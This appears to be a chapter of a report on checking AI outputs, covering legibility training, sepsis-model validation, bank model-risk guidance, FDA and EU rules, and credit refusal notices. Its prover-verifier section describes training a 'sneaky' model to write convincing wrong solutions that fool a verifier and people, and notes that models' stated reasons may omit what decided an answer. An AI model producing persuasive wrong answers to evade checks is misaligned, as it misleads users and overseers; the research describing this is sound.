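The insurer could spend another 17 hours reviewing 100 summaries chosen at random from the other 800. That would bring the total to 50 hours, still less than reviewing everything would take. Reviewers would probably catch only one or two more errors, but the insurer would learn roughly how common confident errors are. If it finds several in one group of patients, it can review every summary for that group.

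### Training models to write checkable answers

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to get the right answer. It became more accurate but began to solve each problem in several ways within one text, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

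The researchers then tried a method that involves a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier trains on right and wrong solutions to problems with known answers, and gives each solution a score for how convincing it is.
2. The prover writes solutions in two roles. In the "helpful" role, the training rewards correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it rewards wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
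3. The verifier trains again from the start, with the new solutions added to its examples, and the cycle repeats.

The sneaky solutions make the verifier harder to fool, so the helpful prover has to write solutions whose steps a weaker model can follow. People also found these solutions easier to follow, as the researchers had hoped. Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as they had judged the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

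The solutions were less accurate than those of the model trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the figures at 60% and 80%. A lawyer or doctor might accept some loss of accuracy if she could catch many more of the remaining errors, but it would be hard to make up for a 20-point loss by checking.

The training also produces a model, the sneaky prover, that is good at writing wrong solutions. In a pilot study, people became worse at spotting its errors as the training went on, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that the study may have been flawed. The training worked with a verifier about a thousandth of the prover's size. A verifier a tenth of that size made the training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to follow.

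Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and a translator model rewrites the solution to make it easier to check while keeping the same final answer. Accuracy was 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after. Their own version of the earlier method reached only 22.3%, perhaps partly because it left no room for reasoning before the solution.

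The translator has to keep the first model's answer even when the answer is wrong. In that case it writes a justification for a mistake, and the user depends on the checker to catch the error. Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. Both methods also need thousands of problems with known answers. School mathematics has plenty of these, but a developer would struggle to find as many legal or medical questions with a single answer that experts agree on.

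## Testing and auditing on the user's behalf

A physician who sees a sepsis score of 72 needs to know how often patients with similar scores have developed sepsis, but she sees too few cases to work that out herself. Hospitals, banks and regulators can test AI tools for the professionals who use them, though many do less testing than those professionals might assume.

### Whether reliability can replace understanding

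The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should care more about whether a medical AI system is accurate than about whether anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still do not fully know why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. They had good reason to prescribe both drugs because patients did better on them. The review *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* describes a similar argument that uncertainty has always been central to medicine, so opaque AI is not radically new.

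London also warned against putting a good theory ahead of test results. For example, in the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predicted death. A large trial then found that patients on these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that a doctor can be justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is right most of the time and she has good evidence of this. The evidence can come from tests of the software, its record in use and experts who know the field. They added that a reliable output does not settle what the doctor should do, since a patient may not want the treatment that a correct prognosis suggests. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* uses the example of a physician who believes that a sepsis model is trustworthy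 to examine what would justify such a belief.

The comparison with drugs has weaknesses. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule every year, but a software update can change how a model behaves overnight. Human bodies also differ less between hospitals than medical records do. One hospital may order blood tests for nearly every patient and another only for those who look ill, so the same model receives different information about similar people.

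These objections show that AI needs more extensive and more frequent testing than a drug does, but not that an explanation would be a better reason to rely on it than test results. Still, understanding how a system works can help people predict where a test result will stop holding. For example, a hospital that knows its pneumonia detector responds to whether an X-ray came from a portable machine can predict which wards will have false alarms.

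### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US company that sells patient-record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Its first version was a regression with fixed weights, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. An expert could therefore have followed the calculation if the model had not been proprietary.

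Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on patients at the University of Michigan and published the results in 2021. The model had an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing, and it caught 33% of sepsis cases, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. It also correctly gave no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis. About 7% of patients had sepsis, so for every 1,000 patients the results were roughly:

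| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Of the 181 patients with an alert, 23 had sepsis:

23 / 181 ≈ 0.127, or about 13 in every 100

The published figure was 12%, and the small difference comes from rounding. Most alerts were false because patients without sepsis outnumbered those with it by 13 to 1. Even a modest error rate in the larger group produces more false alerts than the smaller group could produce correct ones.

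A doctor on the ward would have noticed the false alarms, which made up about seven in every eight alerts. The 47 missed patients would have been much harder to notice because they were scattered among 819 people with no alert. To find them, someone had to compare thousands of scores with what later happened to each patient.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in independent tests elsewhere. One likely problem was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors usually order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so an alert that depends on the order may come too late to be useful.

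### What changed in the second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It adds up the predictions of many decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret than the first, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version did better on every measure at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

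To compare the sites, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis who got no alert | Alerts that were right | Score needed for an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 88% | 26% | 29 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 94% | 25% | 37 |
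| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 20% | 35 |

MetroHealth's model raised false alarms for 4% of patients without sepsis, a third of the rate in Oregon. Yet a smaller share of its alerts were correct, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. At Michigan, 13% of alerts were correct, about the same as in 2021, but the model now caught 60% of cases, up from 33%. The two Michigan studies defined sepsis differently, so this comparison is rough.

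The same score also meant different things at different hospitals. A score of 20 would have triggered an alert at Michigan but not at Emory, where the threshold was 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients.

These figures count an alert as right if the patient developed sepsis at any later point in the stay, but a doctor usually wants to know whether to act now. Only 2% to 4% of the high scores came in the four hours before sepsis began, so staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 high scores to find one such case.

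The researchers also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because Epic recommends ignoring the scores at that stage. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. For the patients the model caught, its typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test. The study measured predictions, so it cannot show whether the warnings saved lives.

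The case gives London's argument some support. The first version was the simpler model and performed worse, and hospitals learned this from test results, not from an explanation. But the tests also show that results can transfer poorly between hospitals. Each of the four health systems adjusted the model to its own records, so a fifth hospital that does the same will have an untested version. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital run its own test, and note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without one. In August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the original model.

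### How a hospital can run its own test

A hospital can start by running the model silently, recording its scores without showing them to anyone. After a few months, staff check the scores against which patients developed sepsis, choose a threshold and see whether the results differ by age, sex or ward. They repeat the comparison after any software update or change in how the hospital records patient data.

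Small hospitals may struggle to collect enough cases. Suppose 20% of alerts are right and a hospital wants to measure that figure to within 4 percentage points, with 95% confidence. It needs:

0.2 × 0.8 × (1.96 / 0.04)² ≈ 384 alerts

If a hospital treats 5,000 patients a year and the model flags 5% of them, this takes about a year and a half. By then the vendor may have changed the model. Several small hospitals could pool their results, but the variation between the four health systems suggests that an average might not fit any of the hospitals well.

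Physicians also need to see the results in a form they can use. Beside the score, the screen could show that 20 of every 100 patients flagged at this hospital develop sepsis, and that the model misses 40 of every 100 cases. A doctor can see from the second number that the absence of an alert is weak evidence that her patient is safe.

### How banks validate their models

Banks have a more formal tradition of testing. US regulators set out their expectations in 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7, which they replaced on April 17, 2026. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other bank regulators, divides validation into assessing the model's design, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and continuing to monitor it.

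Validators assess a model's design, or conceptual soundness, by asking whether its data and assumptions suit its purpose. For example, a bank may have fitted a loan-default model to existing customers and now want to use it for people with no credit history. If a model is too complex for anyone to review its theory, validators can compare it with other models or use methods such as SHAP to measure which inputs matter.

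Next, they compare predictions with outcomes. Suppose a model gave 2,000 approved borrowers a 5% risk of default each. If the model is right, about 100 will default, and the number will usually fall between 80 and 120. If 160 default, the model underestimates the risk and the bank should recalibrate or rebuild it. The bank cannot make this comparison for applicants it refused, so the evidence is weakest for the people whom an error hurts most.

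Monitoring means repeating these checks as customers, products and market conditions change. A model that predicted defaults well while jobs were plentiful may do badly in a recession.

The guidance defines "effective challenge" as critical review by people with the right expertise, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. The Federal Reserve also points out that feedback from a model's users, such as loan officers, can improve it. If several applicants show an officer that the model has counted debts they already repaid, the officer can report a fault that might not show up in the overall default rate.

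The same principles apply to models that a bank buys, even if the vendor withholds the code, data or method. The bank should still learn what it can about the design and test the model's performance. It needs only the vendor's scores and its own loan records to compare outputs with outcomes, so trade secrecy doesn't justify skipping that comparison.

### What the 2026 bank guidance leaves out

The new US guidance is not binding, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for ignoring it. Regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it may also apply to smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models.

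The version of *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew several older documents, including 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and a handbook for examiners. The handbook had called for a judgment on whether a model was explainable enough for its use. The new guidance mentions interpretability only as one possible way to check a model's design.

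The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), which it describes as new and rapidly evolving. It leaves each bank to decide how to control them. The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that scores a loan applicant, but not a language model that summarises her file for the loan officer. If the summary leaves out her second income, the officer may refuse her even though the score was correct.

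In April, the regulators said they would soon publish a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. There was no sign of it by mid-November 2026. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which helped write the guidance, has published a separate request, but it is about examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. Meanwhile, examiners have been asking banks how they use AI in lending, how they oversee vendors and whether they can shut a system down, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

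On November 4, the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title uses the federal government's new name for AI. The framework ties the strength of controls to the harm a system could do, regardless of how sophisticated the system is. A simple program that can start payments may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026). According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the framework's examples place real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second highest.

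The OCC's supervisory framework for AI creates no new requirements for banks. But it recognises that a single validation before launch may not be enough for a system that gives varying answers or changes when a vendor updates it, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). The framework also covers whether the people who oversee a system have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene.

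An institution can test a language model on questions to which it already knows the answers. A law firm could use research questions from closed cases, and a bank could use loan files that its staff have already summarised. Asking each question several times would show how much the answers vary. But even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If the true error rate is 3%, the chance of finding no errors in 100 independent answers is:

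0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%

The firm can therefore be fairly confident only that the error rate is below about 3% for questions like those it tested. When the vendor switches to a new model, the firm has to repeat the test.

### Allowing models that nobody can fully explain

Some regulators outside the United States require more understanding. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says a model that a bank has bought is unfit for use if the bank does not fully understand it. Such a rule would exclude most language models if applied strictly. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise in *Managing explanations*. They work at or with the Financial Stability Institute, which helps financial supervisors around the world, but the views in the paper are their own.

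They would first ask a bank to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than a simpler one under a range of conditions. Rudin's milder proposal asks for much the same comparison. If the complex model is clearly and significantly better, supervisors could let the bank use it even though it falls somewhat short of their standards for explanation. In return, the bank would have to:

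- test often whether the model's outputs stay stable, sometimes with the help of outsiders;
- monitor the outputs and strengthen its controls on data and human oversight;
- install automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme conditions;
- be ready to stop using a high-impact model quickly if someone finds a serious flaw.

Stability tests can miss consistent errors. A model that always overestimates the risk of older applicants can pass them. To find that fault, the bank has to compare predictions with outcomes for each age group.

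Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses, because a bank gains if its model makes its loans look safe. One of their suggestions is a stricter output floor, which limits the damage from a wrong model even if nobody discovers the error. A bank's capital requirement depends on its total risk-weighted assets. Under the international Basel III rules, a bank's models cannot reduce that total below 72.5% of the figure a standard formula gives. If the formula gives £100 billion and the bank's models give £60 billion, the bank has to use £72.5 billion. A floor of 85% for an opaque model would raise this to £85 billion.

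Their proposals depend on the opaque model being much better, which is not always true. They cite a Canadian report that disputes whether complex models necessarily predict more accurately, and recent benchmarks on tabular data showed only modest average gains from such models. A supervisor should ask to see the opaque model compared with a simpler one on the bank's own data before granting any exception.

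### The US test for clinical software

In the United States, software intended to diagnose or treat patients generally counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some software for clinicians. To qualify, a function must meet all of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart tracings.
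2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the developer does not intend her to rely mainly on them.

The last condition resembles verification. Software that recommends a lower dose because a patient's kidney function has fallen can show the laboratory result and the passage in the prescribing guideline. The physician can read both and decide for herself. Software that reads X-rays fails the first condition, so it remains a device no matter what explanation it gives.

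FDA set out its current interpretation in its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026). It recommends that the developer describe in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how its method works, what data the developer used and how well the software performed in tests. The software should also flag relevant patient information that is missing. FDA does not expect a physician to follow the whole calculation, so a complex or proprietary model can qualify in principle.

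Urgency counts against a product because a doctor who has to act within minutes has no time to review the basis of a recommendation. FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers only one option, if only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. This may spare doctors a list of pointless alternatives, but it also makes it easier to accept the software's choice.

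The test concerns how the developer designs the software and intends it to be used, not whether doctors review anything. Even if a product presents every source clearly, doctors could accept its advice without opening any of them.

### Whether a language model can pass

Whether a language model could pass depends on what counts as the basis of a recommendation. If the basis is the medical evidence, a model could pass for some tasks. For example, if it recommends stopping a drug, quotes the warning in the official prescribing information and links to the patient's latest potassium result, the physician can confirm both in a minute.

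If the basis means what actually led the software to its recommendation, a language model is much less likely to pass. The tests with planted hints showed that its stated reasons may leave out what decided the answer, and a physician reviewing those reasons would then not be reviewing the basis in this sense.

The FDA's recommendations on plain-language disclosure are hard to meet for a product built on a general-purpose model. The company selling the product often does not know what text the model was trained on. It can describe the method only in broad terms, and its test results may no longer apply after the developer updates the model. The company can still report how often the whole product answered a defined set of clinical questions correctly, which would be more useful to a physician than a description of the neural network.

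A narrow tool that finds a guideline and matches it to facts in the record therefore has a reasonable case for the exclusion. The case is weaker for an open-ended chatbot that weighs twenty symptoms and proposes a diagnosis, because the physician would have to repeat most of the diagnosis to review its basis and could not review a relevant finding that the model left out. The exclusion covers only software for health professionals, and FDA notes that its other digital health policies still apply to device software intended for patients and caregivers.

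### What health-record vendors must disclose

Even when the FDA does not regulate a prediction tool, a hospital may be able to learn about it through the rules for patient-record software. The US health department runs a certification programme for such software, and hospitals need certified products to avoid cuts in some government payments. Since January 2025, a developer that supplies a predictive tool with its certified software has had to give users access to 31 facts about the tool. They include its intended use, the data behind it, and how the developer checked its accuracy and fairness and how often it updates the tool.

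For a tool like the sepsis model, this would let a hospital compare the patients in the training data with its own and ask whether anyone outside the company had tested the model. But the developer may state that some information, such as the results of outside tests, is not available. The requirement also sets no minimum accuracy, so a developer whose tool performs poorly can comply by disclosing that.

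In December 2025, the department proposed removing these disclosures from the certification rules as part of a wider reduction in regulation. A hospital that wants the information should therefore require it in the purchase contract, along with notice of updates and permission to publish the hospital's own test results.

### Transparency and oversight in the EU

The European Union's AI Act places similar duties on developers of "high-risk" systems. These include most AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, and AI in many medical devices. A private lawyer's research tool usually falls outside this category, even if the lawyer asks the same question as a judge.

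Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with instructions that state its purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. A hospital could use these performance figures to decide which patients need extra care, but the figures would come from the developer's tests and might not hold at that hospital.

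Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Depending on the risks, those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

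Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 requires an interpretable model. A bank could meet Article 13 with an opaque model if the instructions and displays let staff interpret the scores correctly. Article 14 is harder to satisfy in substance, because knowing about automation bias does not reliably prevent the bias. A trial with planted errors would be better evidence that the intended users can oversee the system.

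These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026 to uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring and court work, and a year later to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028. Until then, a European loan officer or physician who wants to know how accurate a system is must rely on older laws for banks and medical devices, or on an employer that asks the vendor.

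## Reasons owed to a person refused credit

A bank can test its credit model thoroughly and still refuse an applicant because her file contains someone else's debt. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require the lender to give her its reasons. The lender's adverse action notice can alert her to the mistake. The same duty applies when a lender closes an existing account or refuses to raise a credit limit. The lender must notify her of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application.

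A lender must give specific reasons, so it cannot simply tell an applicant that she failed to reach its minimum score. The reasons must also be accurate. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the notice rule by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires a lender to name factors that it actually considered or scored. The lender must include every principal factor, even one whose link to repayment may be unclear, such as the age of a car. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence", for example, and leave the applicant to work out that she moved too recently. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help her.

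An inaccurate reason can lead an applicant to gather the wrong evidence. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a bank that refused a mortgage to a temporary resident with strong credit and a sufficient income, because it could not tell whether the income would continue. If the bank gave "insufficient income" as the reason, the applicant might send more payslips, although the bank never doubted the amount. The column recommends a reason such as being unable to determine that the income is stable or will continue. An applicant who reads that can look for evidence about future work.

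### From a score to a notice

On the invented scorecard, the applicant scored 300 and needed 350. She lost the most points on credit utilization (90) and payment history (80), so the lender would list those two as the principal reasons for refusing her.

Counting the points lost from the maximum could put account age on nearly every notice if hardly anyone gets full marks for it, even when the applicant's accounts are older than average. The CFPB's interpretation describes two methods that avoid this by comparing the applicant's points with an average. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The averages below are invented.

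| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the cut-off | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 120 | 165 | 45 | 155 | 35 |
| Credit utilization | 60 | 75 | 15 | 115 | 55 |
| Account age | 80 | 75 | −5 | 85 | 5 |
| Recent inquiries | 40 | 40 | 0 | 45 | 5 |
| Total | 300 | 355 | 55 | 400 | 100 |

Both methods give the same two factors, but in a different order. People who only just passed also used much of their credit, so this applicant differs from them mainly in her payment history. On a scorecard with a dozen factors, the choice of group could determine whether a factor appears on the notice. The lender may use either method, or any other that gives substantially similar results.

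The reasons must also come from the stage at which the application failed. If the applicant was refused on the score alone, the lender must list scored factors. If she passed the score and a loan officer then refused her, perhaps over a doubtful payslip, the lender must list what the officer considered and cannot let the software fill in "credit utilization" instead. Some lenders send borderline scores to an officer, and if the officer refuses, the lender must give reasons from both stages.

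A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender to disclose any credit score it used in refusing an applicant, along with up to four key factors that lowered the score (five if one of them is the number of inquiries). The lender must still give its own reasons for the refusal, which may differ from these factors. For example, high card balances may have lowered a credit bureau's score the most, while the lender refused the loan because the applicant had just changed jobs, which the score did not take into account.

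### Reasons from an opaque model

An opaque model has no points to compare, so a lender might rank its inputs by their Shapley values, which divide the gap between a prediction and a baseline among the inputs. On a scorecard, this gives the same answer as the CFPB's methods. A scorecard only adds points, so each factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the average for whichever group serves as the baseline. With an opaque model, the developer has to make more choices, each of which can change the reasons in the notice.

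One of these choices is the baseline, the group the applicant is compared with. Both groups in the CFPB's interpretation are reasonable, but a developer who simply uses the model's training data may end up with a different group, because that data usually describes past borrowers, all of whom the lender approved. The applicant might stand out from those borrowers for her low income, but from people who barely passed for a missed payment.

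Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Suppose a model puts the risk of default at 20% for people with high utilization and 10% for everyone else. It also receives the number of cards each person holds, but ignores it. Half of the lender's applicants have many cards and high utilization, and the other half have few cards and low utilization, so the average risk is 15%. For an applicant with many cards and high utilization, the shares depend on how the software fills in a missing input:

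| How the software fills the gap | Share for utilization | Share for number of cards |
|---|---|---|
| With values from any applicant | 5 points | 0 points |
| With values only from applicants who match the known facts | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |

In the second row, high utilization can be inferred from her many cards, so the number of cards gets half the attribution. A notice based on these figures could list a factor that had no effect on the score, although the reasons must relate only to factors the lender scored. The first method avoids this error but tests the model on unrealistic applicants.

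Lenders also have to translate inputs into reason codes, the short standard phrases that appear on notices. A model may have several inputs that describe much the same thing. Suppose an applicant's added risk divides like this:

| Input | Share of the added risk |
|---|---|
| Recent missed payment | 6 points |
| Recent credit inquiries | 5 points |
| Credit utilization | 4 points |
| Total card balance | 4 points |
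| Number of cards near their limit | 4 points |

If the lender lists the two largest inputs, the notice will include the missed payment and the inquiries. If the lender first groups the last three inputs under a code for card debt, they add up to 12 points and become the main reason. Grouping makes the notice more useful here because her card debt matters most.

Grouping inputs under one code can also hide a reason. If an old, well-managed account lowers her risk by 7 points and a default raises it by 8, the code for "credit history" shows a net increase of only 1 point and will probably be left off the list. She would not learn about the default, which might belong to someone else. A lender can reduce this danger by grouping only inputs that describe the same fact.

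The lender can also check the finished list by running the model again. For the applicant with a 30% risk in the earlier example, changing either her utilization or the missed payment brings her under the lender's limit, so both belong on the notice. If changing a listed factor barely changes the risk, someone should find out why it was listed. The lender can run this check on thousands of past refusals before using the method on real notices, but the applicant and the loan officer usually can't.

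### Complexity as an excuse

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that the law does not permit a lender to use a complex algorithm for a credit decision if doing so means it cannot give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. A lender cannot defend itself by arguing that its model is too complicated to yield exact reasons, or that it does not understand its own methods.

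The CFPB wrote in the circular's first endnote that post-hoc explanations approximate the model, so a lender must be able to validate their accuracy. It added that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. The endnote does not describe a validation method. A lender that follows Rudin's advice and uses an interpretable model largely avoids the problem, because it can read each factor's contribution directly from the model.

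A year later, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed the wording of notices. Regulation B includes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons, but the CFPB considered it unlawful for a lender to tick the closest reason if it is not the real one. For example, if an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough, even if the lender thinks the profession predicts income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender may have to name the type of shop or goods.

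These examples matter more as lenders use data from outside the credit file. An applicant expects a lender to look at her debts, so she may guess that they caused a refusal even if the notice is vague, but she is unlikely to guess that her profession or shopping did.

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other guidance documents. In the Federal Register (2025), it said that it would issue guidance only when doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back its own enforcement. It also said that many of its guidance documents went beyond the law, but did not say this about either circular. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

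The duty did not change. The National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy organisation, points out that the statute, Regulation B and the official interpretations all remain in force (NCLC, 2025). The circulars never had the force of law, so a lawyer can still use their reasoning in court, although a judge may find it less persuasive now that the CFPB has withdrawn them. A lender that sends vague notices has less to fear from the CFPB than it did in 2023, but state attorneys general and other federal regulators can also enforce the law.

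The CFPB also amended Regulation B itself, effective July 2026. The core changes that the National Law Review describes concern discrimination claims, statements that discourage applicants and special lending programmes, not the content of notices.

### When a credit score is a decision

In the European Union, an applicant's rights depend partly on who made the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. It also entitles the person affected to meaningful information about the logic involved. But a lender often buys its scores from a credit agency. The agency could say that it did not make the decision, and the lender could say that it does not know how the agency calculated the score.

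The EU Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A person refused credit by a lender asked SCHUFA about the data it held on them and asked it to delete allegedly wrong entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract.

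This leaves room for argument about what counts as drawing strongly. The agency's calculation in effect determines the outcome if a loan officer rejects nearly everyone below a certain score, but probably doesn't if the officer often approves people with low scores after reading their files.

The SCHUFA judgment did not settle how much an agency has to explain. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reports that the Advocate General, who advises the Court, wanted people to receive both the general weights of the factors and the reasons for their own result. An appeal court in Amsterdam had required only the general weights. The general weights may not help much. In Górski's example, income carries half the weight in a model overall, but one person is refused because of her credit history.

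The Court addressed this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Court held that the credit agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough.

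The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation and has the same weakness. The agency chooses which data to vary, so it might leave out the entry that is wrong.

Trade secrets do not automatically defeat the request. An agency that believes the information includes a trade secret must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the agency's interests against the applicant's and decides what she may see. A country cannot make a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets. This process protects the applicant from a company that calls everything secret, but it is slow for someone who wants a phone contract. In the United States, a notice rarely needs to raise this conflict, because naming a few factors reveals very little of the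 formula.

### Newer rights in the EU

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which national laws must apply from November 20, 2026, gives borrowers a right to an explanation in more cases than the GDPR does. The right applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer made the final decision. The lender must give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the logic and risks of the processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision. The borrower may also give her own view and ask the lender to review the decision.

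Article 86 of the AI Act contains a similar right. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems, including most credit-scoring systems, to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. If a person affected by the decision believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

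However, Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. This is persuasive for ordinary consumer loans. But the directive does not cover mortgages, and the GDPR's rule covers only decisions that are solely automated, so Article 86 might still help a homebuyer whom a loan officer refused partly because of a score.

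It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The duties on developers and users of high-risk systems, which are in a different chapter of the Act, have been postponed, and for credit scoring they now start in December 2027. Because Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, a lender could argue that it has no effect until those duties start. An applicant could reply that the right to an explanation does not depend on them. For most refused borrowers, the directive and the GDPR are safer grounds.

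### Justification or explanation

Górski objects to the explanations these laws might produce. He thinks lenders will pass on the output of tools like LIME and SHAP, which developers use to improve models, and that borrowers will not know what to do with it. Reading that her age contributed 40% to a refusal, for example, does not give a borrower an argument. Górski cites research, including his own, in which lawyers who saw such output were unsure what to make of it.

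Górski thinks she needs a justification. He compares the lender to a judge. We ask a judge for the facts, the law and the reasoning that connects them, not for a record of which neurons fired. A Polish judge who relies on an expert cannot simply write that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit agency should meet the same standard. Its justification would set out the facts about the borrower, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and how they led to the refusal.

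This would fill a gap in the American notice. A refused applicant may learn that her profession counted against her, but the lender does not have to explain why it should count. Without that explanation, she cannot easily argue that her profession is irrelevant to her case. A lender that has to justify each factor in plain language may also find some that it cannot justify.

A justification can be convincing without giving the real reason for a decision. A judge's written reasons may also differ from the real ones, but a higher court can test whether the facts and the law support the result. A refused borrower usually has no such court. If the model refused her because a stranger's debt was wrongly listed in her file, the lender could still write a sensible paragraph about her modest income and the need for responsible lending. Every sentence in it might be true, but the error would remain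 in her file.

Suppose the file wrongly includes another person's unpaid car loan. How much she can discover depends on what the lender tells her:

| What she reads | What she can discover |
|---|---|
| Our lending policy protects customers from debts they cannot afford | Nothing about the error |
| Missed payments added 9 points to your risk | Something is wrong, because she has never missed a payment |
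| Delinquent credit obligations | The same, without the number |
| An $8,000 car loan, 90 days overdue | Exactly which entry is wrong |

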